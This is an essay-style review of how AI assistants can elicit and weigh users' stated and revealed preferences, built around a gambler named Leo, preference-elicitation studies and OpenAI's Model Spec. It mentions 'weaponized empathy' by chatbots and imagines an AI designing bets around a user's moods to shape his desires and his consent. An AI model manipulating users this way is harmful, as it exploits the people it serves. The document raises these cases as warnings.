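This ability involves more than putting a preference into words, because participants also needed a good negotiating strategy. A bad strategy loses money however clearly someone explains it. But people who instruct an assistant often have to both choose a strategy and explain it, so an assistant that relies on written instructions will probably serve some users better than others. Ellis and Huang similarly found that prompts fell less far behind choices among people who were more patient and more comfortable with AI.

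### How people describe their use of AI

Usage logs offer another way to compare what people say with what they do. Anthropic (2025) used a tool called Anthropic Interviewer to have Claude interview 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each about working with AI. Of the participants, 65% described AI's main role as collaborating with them, and 35% as doing tasks for them. Anthropic's analysis of actual conversations with Claude gave a more even split, with 47% of tasks collaborative and 49% automated.

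One could conclude that people exaggerate how much they collaborate. They might have a reason to, since 69% of the general workforce sample mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. But the interviews count people and the logs count tasks, which is enough to produce a gap of this size. Suppose that 65 people out of 100 bring ten tasks a week to Claude and collaborate on seven of them, while the other 35 bring twenty tasks and collaborate on five. All 100 can truthfully say which way of working is their main one. The logs will contain 1,350 tasks, and the collaborative share will be

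$$\frac{65 \times 7 + 35 \times 5}{1350} = \frac{630}{1350} \approx 47\%$$

The comparison is only weak evidence that people misreport how they use AI, because the difference has other possible explanations. Anthropic recruited the professionals through crowdwork platforms, so they may differ from the users in the logs. The professionals may also use other companies' chatbots for some tasks, or rework Claude's output after the conversation ends.

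The interviews contain a clearer mismatch, though it is self-reported. All 125 creative professionals said they wanted to stay in control of their work, but many admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions. One artist put the split at "60% AI, 40% my ideas".

A later edition of Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, had better data for comparing what people say they do with what they actually do. It linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to a random sample of up to 20 of each person's sessions in May and June 2026. However, its main findings are about people's expectations, not whether they describe their habits correctly. For instance, people who hand over whole tasks most often are also the most optimistic about what AI will do for their pay and job security.

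Linked data of this kind could show whether people as a group misjudge how they use AI, but it would be less reliable for an individual. If half of someone's sessions are automated, the share in a random sample of 20 will typically be off by about 11 percentage points. Researchers would also have to check that users' definition of "collaboration" matches the classifier's. For example, Anthropic counts a conversation as automated if someone asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual, but after five rounds of this, the user might well call it collaboration.

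### Systems that ask about values

If people leave things out of their instructions, an AI system can ask about what is missing. Someone who says they like articles about tennis may follow the professional tour or may want to improve their serve, and a single question can settle which. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for this called generative active task elicitation, or GATE. GPT-4 interviewed each user for five minutes and chose each question based on the earlier answers. Depending on the version of the method, it asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up specific cases for the user to judge.

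The researchers tried GATE on three topics: which news articles a person would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. After the interview, the user and the model separately judged a new set of cases. If the model gave an 80% probability that the user would say yes, it scored 0.8 if the user said yes and 0.2 if the user said no. Interviews often produced better predictions than prompts that users had written themselves or examples they had labelled. Users also said the interviews took less effort and raised points they hadn't thought of.

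Li and colleagues checked GATE against further answers from the same people, so someone who said they would like to read an article didn't have to read it. For the questions about theft, further answers are a reasonable test if the aim is to learn people's moral opinions, but they don't show whether those people would steal if they were hungry.

*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) proposes *moral graph elicitation*, a process that tries to find out which values people consider wise. It collects descriptions of values from many users and links them in a *moral graph*. Each link names a situation and two values, and records that the second is wiser than the first in that situation. For example, a graph might record that when a friend asks whether to quit their job, helping them work out what they want is wiser than giving them a quick answer. Observing behaviour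 couldn't confirm or refute such a link, because people can fail to live up to a value they rightly consider wiser. The graph is meant to capture something closer to considered preferences than to a forecast of what people will do.

More recent systems are designed to ask fewer questions, or none. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) presents one that estimates a person's values from their answers so far, then asks the question expected to be most useful for predicting the rest. It stops when the remaining questions are expected to add little. On the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire about religion, politics and similar subjects, it stopped after 6% of the questions and kept 94% of the improvement that a person's full set of answers would have given in predicting their answers to other questions in the survey. Xu and colleagues also tested the system on simulated users with made-up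 tastes in food.

*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) inferred people's values from casual conversation. Twenty people texted with a chatbot over a month, and an AI system then used the messages to predict how each person would fill in Schwartz's value questionnaire. The predictions agreed moderately with people's answers, but overestimated how much they cared about self-direction and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. Each participant then spent two hours examining what the AI had concluded about them, and 13 of the 20 were convinced afterwards that AI can understand human values.

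That check relies on self-reports and users' approval, and approval is weak evidence of accuracy. Ellis and Huang's participants couldn't reliably tell which of two agents predicted them better, even with a bonus at stake. A flattering or plausible portrait might also convince people. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a chatbot uses its apparent understanding of someone against their interests.

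Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, use a person's completed Schwartz questionnaire to adapt a language model's advice. For each request, their system multiplies how much the user cares about each value, relative to the user's own average, by how relevant that value is to the request (0, 0.5 or 1). The model's answer should then reflect the two highest-scoring values. A user who asks about leaving a steady job might get advice centred on security and excitement, even if they care more about tradition in general. The resulting advice matched people's questionnaire profiles more closely than advice from a model given the whole profile. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say that predicting users' choices isn't their goal, so they didn't need a behavioural test. But their system will reproduce any exaggeration in the questionnaire.

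A test against further answers can make a distorted measure look better than an honest one. Suppose that people's values vary with a variance of 1, and that each set of answers adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5. If nobody distorts anything, two sets of answers from the same people have a correlation of

$$\frac{1}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

and either set has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.5} \approx 0.82$ with the true values. Now suppose that some people flatter themselves more than others. This adds a distortion with a variance of 1, unrelated to their values but the same in both sets. The correlation between the two sets rises to

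$$\frac{1 + 1}{1 + 1 + 0.5} = 0.80$$

while the correlation with the true values falls to $1/\sqrt{2.5} \approx 0.63$. A system trained on the flattering answers would score higher on the test and know less about the people. The same arithmetic applies to a system that learns from choices and has to predict more choices, if people's choices contain a steady bias.

Consequences can give people a reason to answer an AI interviewer accurately. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude asked 69 of the company's employees what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. AI agents then traded on the employees' behalf, following instructions based on their answers. Each employee had a budget of $100, and the deals were for real goods, so anyone who overstated what something was worth to them risked paying too much for it. Researchers could also check the answers against behaviour by offering people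 the same deals directly and seeing whether they accept.

### Interviews can shift opinions

In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 2,243 American adults to measure how much an AI interview shifts people's opinions. On seven-point scales, most participants rated whether undocumented immigrants should have a legal way to stay and whether higher tariffs would be good for the country. One group gave only these ratings. A second group then explained each rating to an AI interviewer that was supposed to ask at most three follow-up questions, while a third explained each rating by answering a fixed question about why they held their view. A fourth group talked to the AI before giving any rating. All four groups answered the same rating questions again later in the survey.

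The AI interviewer drew out more reasons than the fixed question did. People who had explained their ratings to it also moved slightly further from the middle of the scale when they answered again than people who had explained nothing. The average shift was 0.064 points on immigration and 0.045 on tariffs. A shift of 0.064 is equivalent to about six people in a hundred moving one step towards an end of the scale while nobody else changes.

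The AI may not have caused the shifts. The fixed question led to similar shifts of 0.057 and 0.024, though these estimates were too uncertain to rule out zero. Explaining an opinion may be enough to harden it a little, even without follow-up questions.

Talking to the AI before giving any rating had a larger effect on one topic. Participants who did this supported legal status for immigrants 0.35 points more strongly than the other groups, but there was no such difference for tariffs. These participants had also just read an instruction that described them as having "thought it through", which may account for some of the effect.

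Austin and colleagues point out that researchers can't say which rating is the "true" attitude. The later one might be closer to a considered preference, because people had reflected on their reasons, or people may have talked themselves into defending whatever they said first. An assistant that holds a single conversation can ignore the shifts towards the extremes because they are small. They might matter more if it asked the same user to justify the same opinion every week, which the experiment didn't test.

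### Learning the wrong lesson from choices

A person can make the same choices for different reasons, so a system that learns from choices can predict well for a while and still misunderstand the person. Suppose an assistant notices that a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and that all of these doctors happen to work in family medicine. The patient may want to understand their treatment or may just like family doctors, and the appointments so far support both explanations equally.

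*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a test that deliberately creates the same ambiguity. A language model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. For example, the user might always choose AI tools that avoid harm and adapt to their users over tools that correct past errors and always behave the same way. The test then swaps the superficial features, so that the harm-avoiding tool always behaves the same way and the error-correcting tool adapts. If the model predicts that the user will pick the harm-avoiding tool, it has generalised by the underlying value; if it predicts the other tool, it has generalised by the superficial feature.

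Across nine models, the predictions followed the underlying value 30% of the time on average, and no model reached 50%. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, and explicitly telling them to follow the underlying value raised it only to 33%.

The other 70% of predictions weren't mistakes in the usual sense. There is no correct answer, because the users are invented and the examples fit both explanations. More examples that fit both shouldn't help, and the models' scores were almost the same with 5 examples as with 40. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, only the observer's assumptions can decide between the explanations. The benchmark measures which assumption the models make, and they mostly assumed that the superficial feature mattered. Ashkinaze and colleagues didn't give the same task to people, so it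 is unclear whether people would rely on values more often.

Real choices are rarely this ambiguous, because the patient will eventually see a surgeon who explains things well or a family doctor who doesn't. The nine models also date from 2024 and early 2025 and include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the 30% is weak evidence of how today's much more capable models would do.

Even so, the benchmark is a reason to be cautious about how well choices worked in Ellis and Huang's experiment. Their new lotteries closely resembled the old ones, so an agent could predict well from a superficial pattern that would fail elsewhere. Words can help where the choices are ambiguous. When Ashkinaze and colleagues told models which values were at stake, the models could match those values to the right options with high accuracy. The patient could resolve the ambiguity in one sentence, by telling the assistant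 that they like doctors who explain things.

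## When words and actions conflict, which should an AI system serve?

An AI assistant should usually do what its user asks. If the request conflicts with something the user has said they care about, the assistant should point this out and let the user decide. This approach rests on a judgement about who has the authority to settle the conflict, which better measurement of the user's preferences can't replace. Even an assistant that knew exactly how much someone wanted two incompatible things would need a reason to act on one rather than the other.

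Suppose Leo tells his AI assistant on a Monday that he wants to quit gambling, then asks it for football betting tips on each of the next four Saturdays. Suppose the assistant also knows everything about him that a perfect questionnaire and a perfect record of his behaviour could reveal. It knows that he sincerely wants to quit, that his urge to bet on Saturdays is just as real, and that tips lead him to bet more. The assistant still has to decide which of these desires to serve when he asks for tips.

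In the earlier equations, words and actions are two imperfect measurements of one value, $v$. In Leo's case both may be accurate, and the dispute is over which to treat as $v$. Telling the assistant to follow instructions doesn't settle this, because a request for tips is an instruction too.

There are at least four things the assistant could serve, some of which are also on Gabriel's list of possible targets:

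| What the assistant serves | What it does on Saturday |
|---|---|
| Leo's choice | Gives him the tips |
| Leo's statement | Declines, and reminds him that he wants to quit |
| What Leo would want after reflection | Estimates whether a calm, informed Leo would bet, and acts on that |
| The norms of its role | Does what a good assistant of its kind should do |

### Serving the choice

The case for giving Leo the tips is that it's his money and his Saturday. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a person's own good is never a sufficient reason to force them to do something or to stop them. One of his reasons was that people usually know their own circumstances far better than outsiders do, so outsiders are likely to interfere in the wrong place. A real assistant might have read forty of Leo's messages and still not know that by "gambling" he meant casinos, or that the football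 bet is the one thing he still does with his brother.

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, which explains the company's public rules for its models, gives a related reason for having models follow instructions even when some people would dislike the result. If OpenAI trained its models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The same worry applies to training a model to act on a company's view of what is good for Leo.

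But Leo's actions may also conflict with each other. In Britain, gamblers can register with GAMSTOP, which blocks them from licensed gambling websites for at least six months, and they can't cancel during that time. Suppose Leo registers on Monday and on Saturday asks the assistant to find a gambling website outside the scheme. Both are actions with consequences, so the assistant can't choose between them by following a rule to respect his behaviour.

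A defender of choice could answer that an AI system should follow a person's latest choice unless that person has deliberately restricted their own later choices. Several British banks apply something like this rule when they let customers block gambling payments and then make them wait before they can lift the block. The rule is sensible, but it no longer relies on behaviour alone, because it ranks some choices above others according to what the person meant by them.

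Declining to give tips is also much milder than what Mill opposed. He thought it fine to reason and even plead with people. Leo can find tips elsewhere in seconds, though a refusal would matter more if he did everything online through the assistant.

### Serving the statement

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of desire helps explain why Leo's statement might count for more than his bets. People have desires about their desires, which Frankfurt called *second-order desires*. Leo wants to bet, but he also wants to act on his wish to stop rather than on that urge.

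Frankfurt described three drug addicts who have the same craving and all take the drug. The first hates the craving and wants to act on his desire to abstain instead. The second is glad to have the craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. The third doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. If Leo is like the first addict, an assistant that gives him betting tips is serving a desire he wishes he didn't have. If he is like the second, it is helping him. His betting record could be identical in both cases, so the assistant has to learn the difference from what he says or how he reacts after a bet.

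Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order desire is just one more desire. If a desire needs endorsement to have authority, then the endorsing desire seems to need endorsement too, and so on without end. Frankfurt later compared this to checking a sum. Someone who adds up a column of figures, checks it and finds no reason for doubt can stop there, even though they could check again. Similarly, someone who has considered a desire and has no remaining doubts about it doesn't need another level of approval.

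That reply explains why endorsement can come to an end, but people can also endorse the wrong thing. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and he thinks badly of himself when he can't do it. An assistant that served the wish Huck endorsed would have helped return Jim to slavery. Frankfurt can answer that he was explaining which desires are a person's own, not which are good, and that Jim's interests are a reason to refuse Huck whatever Huck wants. The case of someone whose upbringing made them ashamed of their sexuality is harder to answer. They may sincerely disown a desire that harms nobody, and they might be much happier if they accepted it.

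A person can also sincerely state a preference when they know less than they will later. The economist Thomas Schelling discussed a woman who asks her obstetrician to withhold anaesthetic during the birth, even if she asks for it later. If this is her first child, she gave that instruction before she knew the pain she feels when she asks for anaesthetic. Her instruction deserves more weight if this is her third child, because she already knew what to expect.

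### Two users with the same record

Max also tells the assistant that he wants to quit gambling, but he asks it for betting tips every Saturday. He doesn't want to quit, and says he does because he shares the account with his wife, who might read the conversation.

The assistant should give Max's statement little weight in deciding how to treat him, because it is what he wants his wife to believe. Leo sincerely holds the ideal he describes but fails to meet it. The two men look the same in the assistant's log. If the assistant reminds both of them every Saturday that they want to quit, it may help Leo, but it will irritate Max and teach him to be more careful about what he types.

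Other evidence can help to tell them apart, especially steps towards quitting that cost something. Suppose that half the users who say they want to quit are sincere, and that 60% of the sincere ones have blocked gambling payments at their bank, compared with 10% of the others. The probability that a user with a block is sincere is then

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%$$

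For a user without a block, the probability is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%. Not having a block is weaker evidence than having one, because many people who sincerely want to quit never get round to setting one up.

An assistant shouldn't defer to a statement just because it is sincere. Suppose Leo still gambles, but said one Sunday morning that he was finished with it, after losing £300 the night before. He meant it, but his regret may have been as temporary as Saturday's excitement. If he says it again after a winning week, the assistant has better reason to treat it as his settled view. He may also have changed his mind since, in which case the statement is no longer a good guide. The assistant should treat these cases differently, even though the gap between Leo's words and actions is the same size in each.

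### Serving the considered preference

In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a standard that doesn't automatically favour words or actions. He distinguished a person's *manifest* preferences, which their behaviour shows, from their *true* preferences, which are close to considered preferences as Arneson defines them. People can act against their true preferences because of a false belief, careless thinking or a strong emotion. Harsanyi thought it would be absurd to help someone get something they want only because of a mistake.

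This is most convincing for mistakes about facts. Suppose that Leo bets £20 a week on matches where each side has an even chance, and that the bookmaker pays 91p of profit for each £1 he stakes and wins. His average result per £1 is

$$0.5 \times 0.91 - 0.5 \times 1 = -0.045$$

so he can expect to lose about £47 a year on total bets of £1,040. If he gambles because he thinks he is making money, the calculation removes his reason for doing it. If he does it for fun, he may think £47 a year is a bargain. Few people would object to an assistant that told him the figure.

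It's less clear what counts as a mistake when someone has the facts right. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) consider what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for a user. They distinguish between matching what users say, what users do and what users deeply value.

In one example, Nate and Kate are choosing where to eat. Both value a meal at a fashionable new restaurant more than twice as much as a meal at a mediocre old one. The new restaurant takes no reservations, and they have about a 50% chance of getting in. If the old restaurant is worth 1, the new one is worth 2.2 and failing to get in is worth nothing, then trying the new one is worth 0.5 × 2.2 = 1.1 on average. Nate takes the chance, but Kate books the mediocre restaurant.

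Kate knows the odds as well as Nate does. An agent that always maximised the average outcome would override her caution, and some theorists would approve, because they think this is the only rational policy. But Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that people rarely choose this way and are mostly averse to risk. Suppose Kate also says she'd like to be more adventurous, but keeps booking the old restaurant instead of the new one. What she deeply values depends on whether, on reflection, she would see her caution as good sense or timidity, which can't be worked out from the odds.

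In 2016 the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised what they call *preference purification*, a method in which economists try to remove the effects of people's psychological errors and reconstruct what they would otherwise have chosen. The method seems to treat a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Infante and colleagues see no evidence in psychology for such an agent, and they argue that there may be no underlying preferences to reconstruct.

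Infante and colleagues consider a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of two desserts, cake or fruit, is at the front of the counter, a choice economists often treat as an error. They then imagine that the customer has every relevant fact and unlimited powers of reasoning. The cake might still look more tempting at the front, and wanting what looks tempting isn't a mistake of logic. Removing every error of reasoning would therefore leave the customer's preference dependent on the layout of the counter.

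Leo's preferences could change with his situation. On Monday, calm and informed, he prefers to save his money. On Saturday, with the match about to start, he prefers to bet, knowing exactly what it costs him. Calling Monday his rational state assumes what needs to be shown, because someone could equally claim that on Monday he forgets how much he enjoys the match.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner agent. They only need to think that people's preferences are better evidence of what is good for them once the obvious errors are gone. This preserves the modest part of Harsanyi's proposal. The assistant can tell Leo what he loses each year and see whether he changes his mind. If he gives the same answer every time he thinks about it, the assistant has a considered preference to serve, but it has none if his answer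 keeps changing from day to day.

Even a correct prediction of Leo's considered preference wouldn't automatically entitle the assistant to act on it. A surgeon may be certain that a patient would agree to an operation after hearing the facts, but still has to ask. Asking lets the patient decide, and it catches cases where the surgeon was certain but wrong.

### Serving the role

A fourth approach is for AI systems to follow norms suited to their social roles, instead of trying to identify the right preference to satisfy. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) propose this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. For a general-purpose assistant, the target would be the ideal of a good assistant. They reject what they call the *preferentist* approach, in which an AI system is aligned with someone if it satisfies their preferences as far as possible. Like Slovic, they think that people construct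 their preferences and can construct different ones in different contexts. When those preferences conflict, as Leo's do, it's therefore unclear what satisfying them means.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that preferences may be incomplete. Suppose that Leo can't rank a season of betting with his brother against saving the money for a house. If he valued the two equally, an extra £5 towards the house would make him choose it, but it doesn't. A single number for each option therefore can't represent his view, but a range can do better. The house might be worth anywhere from 3 to 8 to him, depending on how he weighs security against company, and the betting from 4 to 6. An extra £5 might raise the house's range to between 3.1 and 8.1, which still overlaps with the range for betting, so neither option is better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that learning a single reward score suits only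 narrow tasks, where people are willing to weigh all their values on one scale.

Under role norms, how a system should respond to Leo depends partly on what kind of system it is. An app for recovering gamblers should refuse to give him betting tips, since he installed it to help him avoid gambling. A football statistics service can answer his question about a team's form without asking about his plans. A general assistant that remembers Monday's conversation is in between, because he relies on it for both his ordinary requests and his longer-term plans.

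People who act for others already work under varied norms. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare lawyers, whose professional bodies set detailed ethical standards, with personal assistants, whose clients mostly decide how they should behave. They draw a similar distinction between AI agents. A *proxy agent* represents the user and copies their attitude to risk, while the developer of an *off-the-shelf tool* sets or tightly limits the tool's attitude to risk.

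The choice between these models would matter a great deal if Leo let an agent place bets for him. Clatterbuck and colleagues' examples include two coin tosses, each worth 4.5 on average. The first wins 10 or loses 1, and the second wins 1,000,010 or loses 1,000,001. A proxy for a reckless user might accept the second bet, but a tool whose developer had capped its losses would not.

An obvious worry about role norms is who writes them. If the developer does, its views could overrule the user's in the name of good assistance. A betting company, for example, would have its own views about what a good betting assistant does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on the norms. That would be fairer, but they offer it as a direction for research, and developers currently write most of the rules themselves.

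Another objection is that any plausible norm for an assistant includes doing what the user wants, which brings back the original conflict. This seems less serious, because a norm can specify how to handle a conflict without settling which of Leo's desires is the real one. For example, the assistant could mention what he said on Monday, ask whether it still applies and accept his answer. Unlike the other three approaches, this one doesn't require identifying the preference that counts before the assistant can act.

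### OpenAI's rules for its models

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses this problem. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of those values. An instruction is therefore strong evidence of what a person values, but other evidence can outweigh it.

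*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage that matters most for Leo. In it, OpenAI warns against following instructions only literally, aiming for the user's immediate approval, or building a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", which replaces the user's judgement with the model's. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more carefully. For example, someone might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise such considerations, but it must not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision.

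This combines several of the positions, since the considered preference gives the model a reason to speak up and the user keeps the right to decide. On Saturday, a model following the passage would presumably remind Leo of what he said and, if he still wanted the tips, give them to him. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position in much the same way, saying that the model should warn people who are making a mistake and then let them make it.

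Memory lets the system remind Leo of what he said on Monday. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how past conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. Mowshowitz adds that the model shouldn't overgeneralise from this history or let it override the details of a request. The system therefore has reason to ask Leo about Monday's statement, but only weak reason to refuse his request because of it.

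The passage gives less guidance if Leo said on Monday, "Don't give me tips, even if I ask." Both messages are instructions about the same thing, and he wrote the first so that the second wouldn't count. Giving him the tips would stop him from using the assistant to control himself, while refusing would hold him to a rule he may have good reason to drop. A waiting period, like the banks', would be a reasonable compromise. Leo's request is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples don't show a model what to do in such cases, because their answers are obvious for several reasons at once.

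The Spec also describes OpenAI's aims better than its models' behaviour. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### Where familiar signs stop agreeing

Leo's case is difficult partly because it's unusual. Most people who regret something also complain about it and avoid it next time, so an assistant would reach much the same conclusion from any one of these signs. Armstrong, who worked with Mindermann on a proof about the limits of learning from behaviour, argues that this agreement depends on people being in familiar situations.

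He compares it to a town that has only two kinds of weather, sunshine and snowstorms. Temperature, wind, cloud and air pressure always change together there, so the residents can tell the weather from any one of them. When the town has its first warm rainstorm, the measurements conflict. Asking which one shows the "real" weather would be pointless, because the residents formed their idea of weather on days when all the measurements agreed.

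A powerful AI system could put people in situations as unfamiliar as that rainstorm. It might offer Leo a new bet every ten seconds, designed around his moods and the teams he loves. He might place hundreds a day, report that he was happy, and regret the bets every night. Even after a quiet month to reflect, he might be unable to say whether he wanted to go back. Some unfamiliar situations would be welcome, such as a world without severe poverty, but people's words and choices might be just as hard to interpret there.

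Armstrong concludes that nobody can decide between the measures in such cases without a theory of what human values are. One alternative is to work out what people would decide under ideal conditions for reflection, and defer to that. He doubts that this is enough, because even under those conditions people might put social pressure on one another, or reflection might change them in ways that they would now find horrifying.

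Even in ordinary life, words and actions can misrepresent what people want, but people usually know when to discount them. In 1919 several Chicago White Sox players took gamblers' money to lose the World Series, and nobody who knew about the bribes would mistake their errors for failed attempts to win. People also expect less honesty in a courtroom than among friends. But they find it hard to state this knowledge as explicit rules, and they have no experience of the situations an AI system might create.

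This also limits the case for letting the user decide. When Leo's assistant asks him on an ordinary Saturday whether he still wants to quit, it has had little part in forming the desires behind his answer. If a system had spent a year designing bets around his moods, it would have shaped both his urge to bet and his answer, so his agreement would do less to justify what the system did next.

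## How should an AI system ask, and how can it combine answers with behaviour?

An AI assistant should ask about specific choices, act on the answers where it can, and ask again on another day before relying on an answer for long. Combining what users say with what they do reduces the noise in both. But when the two disagree, more data of the same kinds can't show which is wrong, so the assistant has to ask the user about the disagreement.

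Most remedies for misleading answers come from survey research, and researchers have tried only some of them with AI systems:

| Why an answer may mislead | Remedies | Use with AI systems so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is at stake | Warnings, certainty ratings, time to think, real consequences, payment schemes | Payment schemes, to price AI subscriptions and AI-written text |
| The person wants to look good | Privacy, oaths, questions about other people, choices between equally admirable options | Privacy, in interviews by chatbots |
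| The person is in a passing state | Asking again on another day | Repeated moral questions, with models trained on the answers |
| The question is too general | Specific cases, variations on a real choice | Interviews that use made-up cases |

### When nothing is at stake

The easiest remedy is to warn respondents, before the questions start, that people tend to overstate what they would pay, and to ask them to answer as if the money were real. Economists call this warning *cheap talk*. One script describes an earlier survey in which 80% of respondents said they would buy a product, but only 43% decided to buy it once it was on sale.

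Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, collected 172 articles that printed such a script. Only twelve tested whether it worked. Three found that it did, four had mixed results and five found no effect. The scripts in these twelve ranged from 36 to 392 words, and the successful ones weren't consistently longer or shorter than the others. One of the five studies that found no effect had no hypothetical bias for the warning to correct.

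Even the successes are hard to interpret. As Xhakollari and colleagues describe them, all three compared people who had read a warning with people who hadn't, and those who had read it gave lower figures. Neither group had to pay, so the lower figures weren't necessarily more accurate. People told that they probably exaggerate may lower their figures even if they weren't exaggerating. Suppose a hotel room is worth $100 to both Ana and Ben. Ana says $100, Ben says $130, and after a warning both lower their answers by 15%. Ben's answer drops to $110.50, closer to the room's value to him, but Ana's accurate answer drops to $85.

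Another approach is to ask people how sure they are. In 1997 Patricia Champ and colleagues found that people said they would donate far more than they did, but the difference was no longer significant among those who were very certain when they said yes. An assistant could easily add such a question, but it is less clear how it should use the answer. Haghani and colleagues, who reviewed 56 tests of ten kinds of remedy, cite one analysis in which using certainty ratings the wrong way made the bias worse, and another in which the ratings varied with irrelevant information.

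Reminding people before every question that they can choose nothing seems to help too. In an experiment with unfamiliar foods by Mohammed Alemu and Søren Olsen, the repeated reminder reduced or eliminated the bias, measured this time against a group that made real choices. An assistant that suggests three hotels can do the same by always offering "none of these".

Giving people time to think has had less consistent results. In several surveys about vaccines and other health matters, people who had overnight to consider their answers said they would pay less, in one case by about 40%. But in a survey in Africa about payments to encourage better hygiene, people who had time to think said they would accept lower payments than people who answered at once. Actual take-up later showed that both groups had underestimated the payment they would need, so the extra time had made the answers less accurate.

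All of these remedies substitute for real consequences, which an assistant can often provide. If a user says they would pay up to $40 more for a direct flight, the assistant can book flights by that rule. But the consequences have to fall on the person who answers. In a survey about renewable energy, people who believed their answers would influence policy said they would pay more, and people who believed they might have to pay said they would pay less. An employee whose answers set the company's travel budget has a similar reason to overstate how much a direct flight matters.

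### A payment scheme that rewards the truth

The best-known scheme for giving people an incentive to answer honestly is the *Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism*. Suppose a week's subscription to an AI assistant is worth $10 to Ana.

1. Ana states the most she would pay.
2. The researcher draws a price at random, say between $0 and $20.
3. If the price is no higher than her figure, she buys the subscription at the drawn price.
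4. If the price is higher, she gets nothing and pays nothing.

Ana can't do better than to state her true value of $10, because her figure determines whether she buys but not the price she pays. Saying $14 changes the result only when the price lands between $10 and $14, and then she pays more than the subscription is worth to her. If she says $7, she misses it at prices such as $8, which she would have been glad to pay.

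The penalty for a wrong answer is small, however. If all prices are equally likely, there is a 20% chance that the price lands between $10 and $14, where Ana would overpay by $2 on average. Saying $14 therefore costs her

$$0.2 \times \$2 = \$0.40$$

on average, which may not be enough to make her think hard about the difference between $10 and $14.

The scheme also depends on people understanding it. Cason and Plott, in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, tested it with a card that anyone could exchange for $2. Participants should have named $2 as its value, but some named other amounts because they misunderstood the rules. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated this in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*. Many people apparently think that the figure they name will be the price, in which case it makes sense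 to name something other than their true value. According to *The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak Mechanism is not Generally Incentive-Compatible in Practice*, the highest possible price also influences what sellers ask for, although it shouldn't.

AI researchers have begun to use versions of the scheme. Participants in *PRISM-X* (2026) talked to AI models and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one model at random and sold access to it at cost to anyone who had offered at least that much. Before bidding, participants had to work out what two imaginary bidders would pay, which should catch the kind of mistake that Cason and Plott found. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), people bid up to $15 to secure the use of a text they had chosen, but the paper warns that the incentive was weak and the bids may be close to hypothetical.

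It is awkward to charge people real money for a slightly better chatbot answer. For *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025), five annotators stated what they would pay to get the better of two responses, but they did not have to pay it. The paper justifies this by citing Murphy and colleagues as having found that real and hypothetical amounts are not very different. That is a generous reading, because the mean overstatement in Murphy and colleagues' data was far larger than the median. Overstatement may not matter much if annotators exaggerate evenly and the amounts are used only to rank the improvements.

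### When people want to look good

Randomised response and list experiments protect people's privacy, so an assistant can't use them to learn much about its own user. Questions about what other people would do have a similar limit.

The *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a more elaborate version of such questions. Respondents give their own answer and predict how many others will give it. An answer scores well if it is more common than people predicted. If 40% of respondents say they would pay for greener electricity and the average prediction was 30%, that answer earns a bonus. People tend to treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think, so they should expect their honest answer to be more common than predicted. In a comparison with real purchases at a grocery store, Luisa Menapace and Roberta Raffaelli found that both this method and questions about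 other people reduced hypothetical bias without eliminating it. Because the scoring requires many respondents, it is available to a company choosing default settings for millions of people but not to an assistant with one user.

Some researchers have asked people to swear to answer honestly. Haghani and colleagues found four choice experiments that tested an oath, and in three of them it didn't change what people said they would pay. None of those three compared the answers with real payments, so the oath may have failed, or people may have been honest anyway.

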